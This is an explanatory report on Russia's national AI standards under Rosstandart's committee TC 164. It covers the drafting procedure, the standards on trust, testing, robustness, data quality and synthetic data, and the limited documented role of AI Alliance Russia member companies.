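# The AI Alliance Russia and national AI standards under Rosstandart's committee TC 164

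## What are TC 164 and the AI Alliance, and how is a Russian AI standard made?

A national standard is a published document that sets terms, requirements or test methods for a product or activity, so that makers, buyers and inspectors can work from the same text. In Russia, the Federal Agency for Technical Regulation and Metrology, or Rosstandart, approves these standards. Most new ones carry the label GOST R, from the Russian for "state standard". Rossiyskaya Gazeta's interview *Глава Росстандарта Шалаев* (2026) puts the number of standards in force at 41,500, on subjects from baby food to power engineering.

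Outside organisations, not Rosstandart, draft the standards. The technical committee for each field, a standing group of companies, universities and public bodies, reviews the drafts. Rosstandart created the committee for artificial intelligence, TC 164, in July 2019.

The AI Alliance Russia is an association of large companies, including the state-controlled bank Sber, the internet companies Yandex and VK, the mobile operator MTS and the oil company Gazprom Neft. It is unrelated to the international AI Alliance founded by IBM and Meta. The Russian alliance has no role of its own in the procedure for making standards, but its member companies, like any other organisation, can propose a standard, draft one, comment on a draft or join the committee.

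### TC 164 since 2019

Rosstandart set up TC 164 by order no. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and its members first met on 6 August. The committee's slides from that meeting, *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), list RVK, a state venture company, as the secretariat, Sergey Garbuk of HSE University in Moscow as chair, and A. Lobunov of the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, as responsible secretary. Garbuk told the members that gaps in the technical rules were holding AI back: users did not trust the systems, there was no standard procedure for comparing them with each other or with a skilled human operator, and data came in incompatible formats.

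The committee also represents Russia, with a vote, in SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC run jointly. TC 164 is a "mirror" committee, meaning that it also follows SC 42's programme at home. Its first structure copied SC 42's fairly closely. It had working groups on foundational standards, big data, the quality of AI systems (SC 42's counterpart deals with "trustworthiness") and applied technologies, plus a fifth group, on education, that had no counterpart in SC 42.

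Garbuk planned to turn the first three groups into subcommittees by 2021 and then add a series of industry subcommittees. Only part of this happened. The data group was the first to become a subcommittee, under a Rosstandart order of 20 August 2020, with Moscow State University as its base. Its chairman is Yuri Hohlov of the Institute of the Information Society, a Moscow research company that also drafts standards. According to *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы* (Hohlov, 2020), the group started with 15 organisations and 32 experts, and the subcommittee had 37 organisations and 77 experts.

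An extraordinary meeting in March 2022 closed the other four working groups to bring the committee into line with GOST R 1.1-2020, the standard on how technical committees operate. Three subcommittees remained, on health care, data and transport, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* (2022). Neither terminology nor quality had its own subcommittee, so the committee as a whole presumably handled work on trustworthiness.

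At that meeting, a representative of the firm National Technologies proposed that the committee set a procedure for handling membership applications and send members the records of votes on draft standards. Neither seems to have been routine in early 2022, which matters for anyone trying to trace company influence.

By the end of that year TC 164 had 63 member organisations, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*. Garbuk still chaired the committee in December 2025, by which time he was acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information. The Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025) gives Garbuk's title as chairman of "TC 164/ITC 566". ITC 566 is a sister committee for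 standards shared with other post-Soviet states.

It is unclear whether RVK still runs the secretariat in late 2026. Hohlov's slides still listed it as the lead organisation in October 2020. The responsible secretary has changed at least twice, with Olga Mironova in the post by March 2022 and Maria Penkova by that December, when Gostinfo (2022), the standards information service, reported on the committee's annual meeting.

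Russia has stayed active in international standards work. In 2022 its experts contributed to 23 draft standards in SC 42, and slides shown at Moscow State University (2024) still describe TC 164 as the permanent national body for that subcommittee. In May 2026 Rosstandart proposed an international standard on the use of AI in metrology, the science of measurement. ISO's members vote on whether to start work, and Rosstandart expected a result before the end of the year, according to Prime's *Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии* (2026). The news agency did not identify the ISO subcommittee that received the proposal, so the proposal shows that Russia is active in ISO generally but is little evidence of TC 164's current influence in SC 42.

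### The AI Alliance

Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru Group (now VK), MTS, Gazprom Neft and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund founded the Alliance in November 2019, about four months after Rosstandart created TC 164. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, chairs the Alliance's supervisory board. In a July 2026 statement, the AI Alliance (2026) described its members as Russia's "leading technology and industrial companies" but did not name them or say how many there were.

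The Alliance runs six industry clubs: finance, agribusiness, transport and logistics, telecommunications, health care, and construction. Vedyakhin credits them with helping members develop common approaches and "standards for the application of technologies". A practice that companies agree on in a club becomes a national standard (GOST R) only after somebody takes it through the procedure below. The July statement mentions neither TC 164 nor any national standard, though Vedyakhin does claim a large part in drafting the federal AI bill.

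One early link connects Sberbank, the Alliance's leading company, to TC 164's programme of work. The slides from the committee's first meeting list the state programmes with which it meant to cooperate, and they list Sberbank as lead organisation for the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". TC 164 later did its 2022 work within that project. This shows that Sberbank was close to the planning and funding in 2019, but it is not evidence that the bank drafted anything.

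### From proposal to approved text

The legal basis for Russian standards is federal law no. 162-FZ, the State Duma's *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2015). Any interested party, including manufacturers, sellers and public authorities, may propose a standard. Rosstandart's head, Anton Shalaev, says the agency never initiates one. He gives the example of the 2026 standard for chak-chak, a honey-coated sweet, which reputable producers requested because rising tourist demand was attracting poor imitations.

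AI standards fit that picture less well. TC 164 works from a multi-year programme, which for 2021–2024 covered data, information security, quality, transport, health care, education and several other areas. According to the Institute of the Information Society, the federal budget paid for 46 of the 54 draft national standards that organisations prepared in 2022, and the drafters paid for the other eight. Whoever pays for a draft did not necessarily propose it, but a standard planned through a state programme and funded by the state is still quite different from one requested by confectioners. Industry can also contribute. The software association RUSSOFT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page lists among its tasks preparing proposals for the 2023 national standardization plan and expert opinions on TC 164's drafts.

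Once a proposal is in the plan, the drafter writes a first version and posts a notice that work has begun. A second notice, which must come at least 60 days later, closes public discussion. Between the two, anyone may send comments, and the drafter collects them and revises the text. Both notices are governed by a 2016 order of the Ministry of Industry and Trade, which Gostinfo's *Draft national standard* (2016) announced.

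The final draft then goes to the technical committee, whose members examine it and vote on whether to recommend approval. Shpunt's *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии* describes this stage for a batch of ten standards, three on basic terms and seven on medical uses. TC 164 published the final versions and gave members until 11 May to finish their review. If the committee recommends approval, Rosstandart issues an order, publishes the standard and sets the date it takes effect.

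The last steps for GOST R 71476-2024, on AI concepts and terminology, took about nine weeks. Moscow State University and the Institute of the Information Society drafted the standard from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989:2022. Rosstandart's catalogue entry, *Искусственный интеллект. Концепции и терминология искусственного интеллекта* (2024), lists an order dated 28 October 2024, publication on 19 November and entry into force on 1 January 2025.

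The earlier stages take much longer. For four data standards, the 2020 plan allowed between seven months and more than two years from first draft to approval. Translating an international standard can be quicker. GOST R 72514, on assessing the impact of AI systems, took effect on 1 May 2026, the year after the international standard it is based on was published (Ershova, 2026, *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session*).

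Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant at the software company Artezio, thought this process was too slow for AI. After reading the ten drafts, he told Shpunt that many already looked out of date because they assumed a model that learns one task from labelled examples, while developers had moved on to adapting large pretrained models. Others in the same article expected revisions every three to five years, or even once or twice a year. It would be hard to revise a standard once or twice a year under a procedure that includes a drafting stage of a year or more, a 60-day consultation and a committee review.

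### Trial standards and legal force

Some Russian AI standards are issued as preliminary national standards, or PNSTs. Like a GOST R, a PNST goes through committee review and needs Rosstandart's approval, but the approval covers only a limited trial, normally up to three years. Users gain experience with the standard during the trial, and at the end it becomes a GOST R, goes back for revision or lapses. This suits subjects that are still changing. For example, Rosstandart's catalogue entry *ПНСТ 836-2023* (2023) cites as its international source a technical report that was still a draft. A PNST is not necessarily quick to write. In August 2026, Telyashev's *В России создали национальный стандарт для синтетических данных* (2026) reported a PNST on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), on which work had begun in early 2025.

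Both kinds are voluntary by default, so a company may ordinarily ignore a GOST R without breaking any rule. Voluntary use is a basic principle of Law 162-FZ, as amended up to December 2020 and published by the state standards publisher, Standartinform, in *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2021).

A company must comply with a voluntary standard once it publicly declares that its product meets the standard, or puts the standard's number on the label or in the product's documentation. Two parties can also write a standard into their contract, which binds only them. Legislation can also refer to a standard and require people to follow it, which is how a voluntary AI standard could come to bind a whole industry.

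Defence products, and some goods connected with state secrets and nuclear safety, come under separate rules that can make standards compulsory from the start. These rules are relevant to TC 164 because its founding slides list the state armaments programme among the programmes it would work with.

### Counting the standards

Russian officials often cite the number of AI standards, and the figures have risen quickly, but they do not all measure the same thing. TC 164 got 40 new documents approved in 2022, which brought the national collection of AI standards to 68. The March 2024 slides from Moscow State University give a figure for TC 164 alone. TASS's *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*, from June 2025, gives Shalaev's figure of about 150 without breaking it down by committee or type.

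| Date | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2022 | 40 | Newly approved through TC 164: 26 GOST R and 14 PNST | Institute of the Information Society |
| End of 2022 | 68 | The 40 above plus earlier AI standards | Institute of the Information Society |
| March 2024 | 76 | TC 164 only: 43 GOST R and 33 PNST | Moscow State University |
| June 2025 | About 150 | AI standards, committees unspecified | TASS |

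Each row counts something different. The 40 is the number of approvals in a single year and the 76 is TC 164's total, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. The figures of 68 and 150 suggest that the collection roughly doubled in two and a half years, but only if Shalaev counted the same way the committee did in 2022.

Shalaev may well have counted more widely. An undated slide deck that cites the 2025 plan, Rosstandart's *Программы стандартизации для развития и внедрения цифровых технологий в России*, lists seventeen other information technology committees, including those for biometrics, robotics and cyber-physical systems. Any of these might produce a standard that touches on AI. The deck also mentions open access to more than 150 AI standards and a programme to develop over 200. The second figure is a target, which people could easily mistake for a total.

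The figure of about 150 is about eighteen months old. An updated total would need to add the standards that took effect in 2026, including GOST R 72514, and subtract the preliminary standards (PNSTs) whose trial periods have expired. It would also need to count a text only once if it was first issued as a PNST and then reissued as a GOST R under a new number.

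## What do the standards require on trustworthiness, testing and data?

GOST R 59276-2020, the general Russian standard on trust in AI, defines trust as justified confidence that an AI system has the quality needed for its task. It sets out the factors that affect quality over the system's life cycle, such as unrepresentative training data during development and changes in users' input data once the system is in service. It also groups the methods for ensuring trust into classes.

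GOST R 59276 is a framework for other standards to draw on, and it sets no score that a system has to reach. At least one standard, the trial standard PNST 836-2023 on AI and functional safety, lists it as a normative reference, according to Rosstandart's catalogue. PNST 836-2023 covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps engineers design safeguards.

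In *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence*, TC 164's chairman, Garbuk (2020), argued that the word's history in the human sciences limits how far it can apply to machines. Garbuk added that ignoring those limits could be dangerous when people use "trustworthy" systems. Defining trust by quality partly addresses this concern, because a buyer then has to ask how well the system does a particular job.

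TC 164's founding slides describe the usual international approach as trust mainly in the development process, and contrast it with trust in the result, which comes from comparing a system's performance with a person's. A technical report on trustworthiness from ISO/IEC (2020) surveys ways to build trust through transparency, explainability and controllability, and leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope. But it also covers ways to assess accuracy, reliability and safety, so the slides' contrast is a little overdrawn.

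### General-purpose models

GOST R 59276 excludes "strong" or "general" AI. In 2020 this probably made little difference, because most commercial systems did one job, such as reading number plates. Companies now build products on large language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions, so it matters whether the exclusion applies to these models.

The President of the Russian Federation's 2019 national AI strategy, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, gives some idea of what Russian officials meant by "strong AI". In English translation, it places strong AI among "prospective", or future, techniques. The same passage mentions the autonomous solution of various problems, automatic machine learning and the automatic design of physical objects. Models in 2026 already do some of this, so on a literal reading the exclusion covers the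 most capable current models. On a narrower reading, "strong AI" would mean only a system that matches people at every kind of mental work, and the standard would still cover today's models.

The federal AI law of 2026 doesn't settle the matter because it uses a different category, the "large foundation model". Lobanov (2026) explains in *Мандат вместо пароля* that the law defines this as a program with at least a billion parameters that serves many different tasks and acts as a base for other software. A model could easily meet this definition without being "strong" in the strategy's sense.

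GOST R 59276 ties trust to a task, so it seems more useful to separate the model from the application. A bank that uses a language model to sort customer complaints can state the accuracy it needs and test for it. The model's developer can't do this for every use that customers will later find. Benchmarks, including the AI Alliance's, measure a model on a fixed set of tasks, but a good score is weak evidence about other tasks. The standard therefore works tolerably well for applications of general-purpose models but is much less useful for judging the models themselves.

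TC 164 has begun drafting standards for more than single-task systems. According to Lobanov, by September 2026 it had published a first draft of a trial standard on multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs work together. Rosstandart had not approved the draft by then.

### Testing against a skilled operator

According to its founding slides, TC 164 started work with a definition of quality that had two requirements. A system's abilities at a particular applied task must meet a set threshold, such as being no worse than a skilled human operator's. Its operation must also pose no unacceptable threat to users, third parties or the environment. The system must meet both requirements, with a set probability, in all the conditions where it might operate.

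The slides describe a test procedure based on this. Testers give a qualified operator and the AI system the same kind of task, using prepared samples of input data. The quality requirements are based on the operator's results, and the system gets a certificate if its results meet them. The slides also mention IBM's August 2018 proposal that developers publish their own declarations of conformity. A certificate from a comparative test would give a buyer stronger evidence than a declaration, provided the tester was independent and the test resembled the real job.

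Comparison with a person suits only some systems. The slides limit the idea of replacing an operator to tasks that a skilled person can already do satisfactorily, leaving speed aside, and mostly with data that human senses can perceive. Diagnosis from medical images would qualify. Other systems work on data with very many dimensions or on signals that people can't perceive, and people do these tasks too poorly to serve as a benchmark. These systems need a threshold based on something else, such as the consequences of an error or the performance of existing software.

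GOST R 59898-2021, in force since 1 March 2022, is the general standard on assessing the quality of AI systems. According to the trade site iot.ru, it covers requirements for the test programme and the quality of development, rules for forming an expert group, metrics, and terms. Under its definition of AI, a technical system must imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results "at least" comparable with those of human intellectual activity on specific, practically significant tasks. Read strictly, this definition is awkward for testers, because a poor diagnostic program would not count as AI at all and so could not be judged bad AI.

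A second quality standard, PNST 842-2023, is still in its trial period. It adopts ISO/IEC 25059:2023, a quality model for AI systems. The model is a structured list of characteristics that gives developers and buyers common terms for specifying and measuring quality, and lets them check their own requirements for gaps (ISO/IEC, 2023). Rosstandart's catalogue lists 1 January 2027 as the expiry date for PNST 842-2023, the same as for the functional safety standard. ISO and IEC are already preparing a new edition of the original, so if Rosstandart makes the present text permanent, it will probably have to revise it soon afterwards.

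Garbuk has continued to work on making tests comparable. Garbuk's *Decomposition Method of Functional Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* divides AI functions into classes based on the structure of human intelligence, so that all functions in a class share the same requirements for how much test conditions should vary. In March 2025 Garbuk presented a broader quality management method at the state standards institute. The method is meant to produce representative estimates of quality in given operating conditions and to make certification less laborious, according to the Russian Standardization Institute (2025). These aims partly conflict, since representative estimates usually need more test cases.

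### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system must classify at least 90% of cases correctly. Testers try it on 100 cases and it gets 93 right. This looks like a pass, but a different 100 cases would have given a somewhat different score. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, from a method that captures the true success rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated tests. For a share *p* of correct answers in *n* cases, the approximate interval is:

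*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 93 correct out of 100, the interval runs from about 88% to 98%. The true rate could well be below 90%, so the test does not establish a pass. A score of 930 out of 1,000 does establish a pass, because the interval narrows to about 91% to 95%. At a score of 93%, testers would need roughly 280 cases to bring the bottom of the interval above 90%.

The calculation is harder when the threshold is based on a person's performance. If a human operator scored 90 out of 100 on a separate sample, the operator's true rate would also be uncertain, and the interval for the difference would run from the system being about 5 percentage points worse to about 11 points better. Skilled operators also differ, so testing only one could set the threshold too high or too low.

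A system can pass on a large sample and still perform poorly under some operating conditions. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are daytime images, of which the system gets 855 right, and 100 are night images, of which it gets 75 right, the total is still 930 and the system still passes. But its success rate at night is only 75%, far below the threshold. A tester who takes seriously the slides' demand about all operating conditions has to identify the conditions that matter, collect enough cases of each and report the results separately. This is expensive, and no finite sample can cover "all possible conditions". A test programme under GOST R 59898 should at least fix the conditions, the number of cases and the pass mark in advance.

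### Robustness of neural networks

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs or surroundings change. The Russian standard on it, GOST R 70462.1-2022, adopts the 2021 international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. PNST 836's catalogue entry gives the number as 70462.1-2021, but Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022) confirms the later year. The standard is the first part of a series and is subtitled "Overview", so it mainly helps testers choose methods. It doesn't specify what result is good enough.

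Its 100-item bibliography covers several kinds of testing. Statistical tests measure error rates on sample data, including data that testers have distorted with blur or sensor noise. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a defined range. Field trials test a system in real use, as researchers did in clinics with a program that detected diabetic eye disease.

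Formal proof comes closest to covering all conditions, as the founding slides demand, but it covers only the range the tester has defined. For example, proving that small changes in brightness will not alter a classification does not establish that the system will work with a hospital's new type of scanner. Field trials can reveal such problems, but only those that arise during the trial, so a careful tester would combine methods.

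The bibliography also includes many studies of deliberate attacks, such as voice commands that a speech recogniser responds to but a person can't hear. Its newest items date from 2020, and none is about large language models. The general ideas still apply to these models, but a developer testing a chatbot against manipulative instructions would have to look elsewhere for methods. Krylov's complaint that the committee's drafts assumed a model trained for a single task applies to this standard too.

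### Data for training and testing

The subcommittee "Data" handles standards on data for AI, big data and analytics. Much of its early work covered vocabulary and architecture. Hohlov's 2020 slides list drafts based on ISO/IEC 20546, an overview and dictionary of big data, and on four parts of ISO/IEC 20547, a reference architecture that includes use cases, security and privacy. The subcommittee also planned some Russian standards, including ones on data-quality indicators and on "sandboxes", which are controlled environments for working with data. HSE University and a computer science centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences were to draft several of the standards with federal money.

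Big-data standards of this sort help organisations describe their systems in the same terms, but do little to help a developer judge the quality of a training set. A different international series, ISO/IEC 5259, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Work on it was only starting when Hohlov presented those slides in October 2020. ISO and IEC published the first three parts in 2024, and Rosstandart adopted them as GOST R 71484 the same year.

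The series divides the work as follows:

- Part 1 is an overview. Rosstandart's catalogue entry for GOST R 71484.1-2024 gives its subjects as data-quality characteristics, the data life cycle and provenance (where data came from), among others.
- Part 2, in force since 1 January 2025, contains a quality model, measures of quality and recommendations on reporting, according to the entry for GOST R 71484.2-2024.
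- Part 3 sets requirements and gives guidance for managing data quality, as the entry for GOST R 71484.3-2024 records.
- Part 4 deals with the process for achieving data quality.

A developer who follows the series has to decide which characteristics matter for the task, measure them, report the results and keep improving the data. For a set of X-ray images, for example, one measure might be the share with a confirmed diagnosis, but the series doesn't set a minimum share. According to the scope note for part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2024), the document defines no detailed process, methods or metrics, and organisations can tailor its reference process to their own needs. Two companies could therefore both comply and still have data of very different quality.

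Test sets need separate treatment because a test can't measure how well a system handles new data if the system was trained on the answers. TC 164 complained in 2019 that there were no standard requirements for compiling training and test samples. Education was one of the first fields to get some. According to Rosstandart's catalogue, GOST R 59900-2021 covers typical requirements for the samples used to test educational AI, and GOST R 59897-2021 covers how organisations collect, store, process, transfer and protect data for such systems. The trial standard on synthetic data adds to these requirements.

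### Does Russia standardize only the testing of AI?

Rosstandart's head, Shalaev, told TASS in June 2025 that other countries had standardized AI technologies themselves, while Russia had gone towards "verification, testing, and evaluation" for specific cases. Shalaev made a similar point in the August 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta interview, saying that the agency standardizes methods of testing AI, not the technologies.

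Several standards that took effect on 1 January 2025, before both statements, don't fit this description. GOST R 71476 is 62 pages of concepts and terminology. Its catalogue entry presents it as a basis for writing other standards and for communication between interested parties. GOST R 71539-2024 describes the processes that an organisation can use to define, control, run and improve an AI system over its life. According to Rosstandart's catalogue entry, it adapts general standards for software and systems by adding processes specific to AI, and organisations can use it when they develop or buy a system. It covers far more than testing, which is only one part of the life cycle.

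Some standards are clearer exceptions. GOST R 71540 sets out a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, the branch of AI that represents expert knowledge in a form computers can use. Its catalogue entry (2024) lists roles, activities, layers and components, which is about as close as these documents come to standardizing a technology. GOST R 71752 specifies what a customer should put in the technical assignment for an AI project, according to its entry (2024). An older standard, GOST R 59277, classifies AI systems and has been in force since March 2021, as its entry (2020) shows.

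| Standard | Subject | Origin | A testing standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOST R 59277-2020 | Classification of AI systems | Russian text | No |
| GOST R 59898-2021 | Quality assessment | Russian text | Yes |
| GOST R 59900-2021 | Test samples for AI in education | Russian text | Yes |
| GOST R 70462.1-2022 | Robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Yes, as an overview |
| GOST R 71476-2024 | Concepts and terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 | No |
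| GOST R 71484, parts 1–3 | Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 | Partly |
| GOST R 71539-2024 | Life-cycle processes | ISO/IEC 5338 | No |
| GOST R 71540-2024 | Knowledge engineering architecture | ISO/IEC 5392 | No |
| GOST R 71752-2024 | Technical assignment | Russian text | No |

These are general standards plus one from education, so they don't fairly represent the whole collection. Still, the claim fits the Russian texts of 2021 better than the 2024 batch, most of which came from ISO and IEC. The 2026 standards on impact assessment and on a transparency taxonomy also come from ISO and IEC, and neither is a test method.

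Shalaev may have meant only that Rosstandart doesn't tell developers which kind of neural network to build, and none of the standards in the table does. But that reading leaves little contrast with other countries, because the international terminology and life-cycle standards don't do so either, and the robustness standard shows that ISO and IEC also work on testing.

Tests for particular industries are a better candidate for a Russian speciality. Shalaev's examples were medicine, transport and remote sensing, and the 2019 plans already included a method for measuring how well software recognises forbidden items in airport X-ray images. If most of the roughly 150 AI standards are of this kind, Shalaev is right about the programme's emphasis but wrong to imply that Russia standardizes nothing else.

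## What part did Alliance companies have in the standards?

Public evidence of the Alliance companies' part in Russian AI standards is patchy, and most of it concerns two firms. Cognitive Pilot, a driverless-vehicle developer linked to Sber, co-wrote a standard on farm machinery. Yandex was one of nine organisations that prepared eight draft standards at their own expense in 2022. Sber, Yandex, VK and MTS also belong to the Big Data Association, which co-wrote the 2026 trial standard on synthetic data. There is no known record of any Alliance company holding a seat on TC 164 or its subcommittees.

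These facts are not equally strong evidence that a company shaped a standard. Committee members review and vote on text that someone else has usually written, and the drafter chooses the wording and thresholds that everyone else comments on. A company that belongs to an association may have written much of the association's draft, or may never have read it. The Alliance's own projects are outside the standards procedure.

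| Company | Seat on TC 164 | Drafting | Through another association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | No record found | Cognitive Pilot co-wrote GOST R 59920-2021 | Big Data Association |
| Yandex | No record found | Self-funded work on an unidentified draft in 2022 | Big Data Association |
| VK | No record found | No record found | Big Data Association |
| MTS | No record found | No record found | Big Data Association |
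| Gazprom Neft | No record found | No record found | No record found |

### Seats on the committee

TC 164 had 63 member organisations at the end of 2022, but the Institute of the Information Society's summary of that year's work names only the institute itself as a member. TC 164's founding slides show 52 Russian experts for SC 42's projects, grouped by type of employer. One group is from commercial companies, which the slides don't name.

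Some other organisations have made their seats public. St Petersburg Polytechnic University announced in *Политех вошёл в состав ключевого подкомитета по стандартизации ИИ для транспорта* that it had joined the subcommittee on AI in road transport, and named the two experts who would represent it. RUSSOFT names Alexey Berezin as its official representative on TC 164. A similar announcement from Sber or Yandex, or a Rosstandart order on the committee's composition, would settle whether those companies have seats. Sber's lead role in the federal AI project makes a seat plausible but isn't evidence of one.

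### Who wrote the standards?

Catalogue cards for Russian standards list the committee and the drafter separately. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 59921.0-2022* (2022), the card for the first standard in a series on AI in clinical medicine, lists TC 164 as the committee and a state health-care institution as the drafter. The institution is presumably the Moscow health department's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine, which the Institute of the Information Society names among the drafters of standards approved in 2022.

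None of the other drafters on that list is an Alliance company. They are HSE University, the Russian Institute for Standardization, Moscow State University's National Centre for the Digital Economy, the GLONASS/GNSS-Forum Association, the Artificial Intelligence Agency, NNK Consulting and the Institute of the Information Society itself.

The same summary breaks down the 46 drafts that the federal budget paid for in 2022. Seventeen were original Russian documents, seven came from international standards, and 22 were "qualimetric" standards (standards for measuring quality) with test data sets. These 22 are the most relevant to the concern that companies are writing the tests they will have to pass. The organisations that worked on the 46 drafts were mostly universities, including a medical school and a university of geodesy and cartography, and again none was an Alliance company.

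The summary mentions Yandex only in connection with eight drafts that organisations paid for themselves. The other organisations were HSE University, Moscow State University's centre, the Institute of the Information Society, ITMO University, Omsk State University, RUSSOFT, the GLONASS/GNSS-Forum Association and a firm called Ar Soft. At least two of these nine organisations must have shared a draft. The summary doesn't match organisations to documents, so it doesn't show which GOST R or PNST Yandex worked on, or whether it wrote a whole standard or contributed to another organisation's. Yandex isn't on the list of drafters whose standards gained approval that year.

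More recent standards fit the same pattern. The institute reported in *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026) that it wrote GOST R 72514, on impact assessment, from its own translation of an international standard. It prepared GOST R 72515, on a transparency taxonomy, the same way with Volgograd State University. Russian companies can do little to shape the requirements of a translated standard, because experts from many countries have already settled most of them in SC 42.

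TC 164's founding slides list the Speech Technology Center, a commercial Russian developer of speech recognition, beside future standards for measuring how well such systems perform, but set no deadline for them. The slides give only the company's name, so tracing any Alliance influence would require checking who owned it at the time and whether it went on to write any standards.

Concern about one organisation having too much say applies more obviously to HSE University than to any Alliance company. HSE drafted standards in several fields, often with federal money, while Garbuk, its director of research projects, chaired the committee that reviewed them. This overlap between drafter and committee is closer than any on record for an Alliance company, but it doesn't show that HSE's drafts got an easier review.

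### The farm machinery standard

GOST R 59920-2021 sets safety requirements for AI systems that steer farm machinery. According to AgroXXI, a farming news site, Cognitive Pilot wrote it with HSE University, and TC 164 oversaw the work. A report in Rossiyskaya Gazeta also names the two drafters, but it shares so much wording with AgroXXI's report that both probably come from one press release. Yuri Minkin, who ran Cognitive Pilot's driverless vehicle department, provided better support when he told Shpunt that the company and HSE had completed the standard together and that Rosstandart had approved it.

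There is therefore good evidence that Cognitive Pilot helped draft the standard, though the standard's foreword would be better evidence than press reports and a company's own statement. Sber's connection to the drafting is less direct. Both news reports call Cognitive Pilot a subsidiary of Sber and of the Cognitive Technologies group, without giving the size of either stake. Neither report mentions the Alliance or says that Sber's own staff worked on the text. The Alliance now has an agribusiness club, but nothing connects it to this standard.

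Cognitive Pilot drew on its experience with its product Cognitive Agro Pilot. This system uses a video camera to find the edge of the uncut crop and recognise people and other machines, then plans a path and steers the harvester. The drafters also used ISO 18497:2018, an international standard on designing highly automated farm machines safely. The Russian text defines operational safety for such steering systems, classifies the factors that affect it, and sets the essential safety characteristics and the criteria for confirming them.

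The company already had a commercial interest to protect. It says that farms in more than 35 Russian regions had fitted the system to combine harvesters during the 2020 and 2021 seasons. A company with that experience is useful in drafting a standard because it knows which failures happen in real fields. It can also, without bad intent, write criteria that suit a camera-based system better than a rival's design. Only a comparison of the criteria with competing products would show whether this happened.

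Cognitive Pilot's publicity overstated what the standard does. The company said that farms could be sure standardized machines would not go out of control, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote that customers could fully trust the new product after Rosstandart's approval. But Rosstandart had approved only a document, and a particular autopilot has to be tested to establish whether it meets the requirements. Garbuk was more accurate when he told the press that such standards set the rules of the new market and "form the market itself".

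### The synthetic data standard

The Big Data Association is separate from the Alliance, but their memberships overlap. Its members include Yandex, VK, Sber, MTS and T-Bank. Its contact with TC 164 dates from the committee's beginning, when it attended a July 2019 meeting to organise the big-data working group, according to slides from Moscow State University's big-data centre, *Инициативная группа по созданию Рабочей группы 2 «Большие данные»* (2019). The slides list none of the Alliance's future members as participants in their own name.

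From early 2025 the association worked with the National Technology Centre for Digital Cryptography, a non-profit organisation, on a preliminary national standard for synthetic data. Telyashev reported in August 2026 that the text combines neural-network methods for generating data, techniques for managing privacy, and quality metrics. Telyashev's article doesn't specify the techniques or the metrics.

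A company trains a generative model on real records, such as bank transactions, and the model learns patterns in them, such as which purchases go together or how spending changes with age. The company then uses the model to produce new records that follow these patterns without copying any customer's history. However, the model can memorise real records. If only one customer in a small town bought a yacht, a "synthetic" record of a yacht purchase there may identify that person.

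Differential privacy is a common safeguard, though the standard may use others. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single person's record has much effect on the output. Formally, take any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. A generating method *M* meets the condition if, for every set of possible outputs *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

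A small ε gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 5, it can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, which guarantees very little. But stronger protection requires more noise, which tends to obscure rare cases, such as fraud, that the developer may want to study.

Quality metrics measure how much is lost by using synthetic data. One common check is to train a model on synthetic records and test it on real ones. Suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of real fraud after training on real data and 74% after training on synthetic data. The bank can then decide whether the gain in privacy is worth the drop of six percentage points.

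The association told Telyashev that good synthetic data made to the standard lose their connection with the original personal information. Whether they do depends heavily on the privacy settings, so a buyer should ask for the results of privacy tests as well as a statement of conformity. The association's members also stand to gain from the standard, which its representative said would open up large volumes of data that had been too sensitive to use. Sberbank and the telecoms companies Rostelecom and MegaFon supported the standard.

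The trial is to last three years, so Rosstandart will probably have to decide the text's future around 2029. Telyashev writes that the eventual GOST would be compulsory for the whole country, but a GOST R is voluntary by default.

It is unclear which committee submitted the standard. TC 164's data subcommittee is an obvious candidate, but according to TC 164's founding slides, it also planned to work with TC 26 (cryptographic protection) and TC 362 (information security) on depersonalising personal data. Either of those could have submitted the standard, since a cryptography centre co-drafted it. Until the foreword or Rosstandart's order shows which committee did, the standard is evidence of what these companies did through an association and shouldn't count as TC 164's work.

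### The Alliance's own benchmarks and clubs

Vedyakhin announced at AI Journey, an annual AI conference, that the Alliance would build a library of reference metrics and benchmarks for machine-learning models. According to its announcement, the Alliance would collect and organise data sets for this purpose, so that companies could compare their models with existing ones and predict more objectively what a model would achieve. The announcement uses the word "standardization" but doesn't mention GOSTs, Rosstandart or TC 164.

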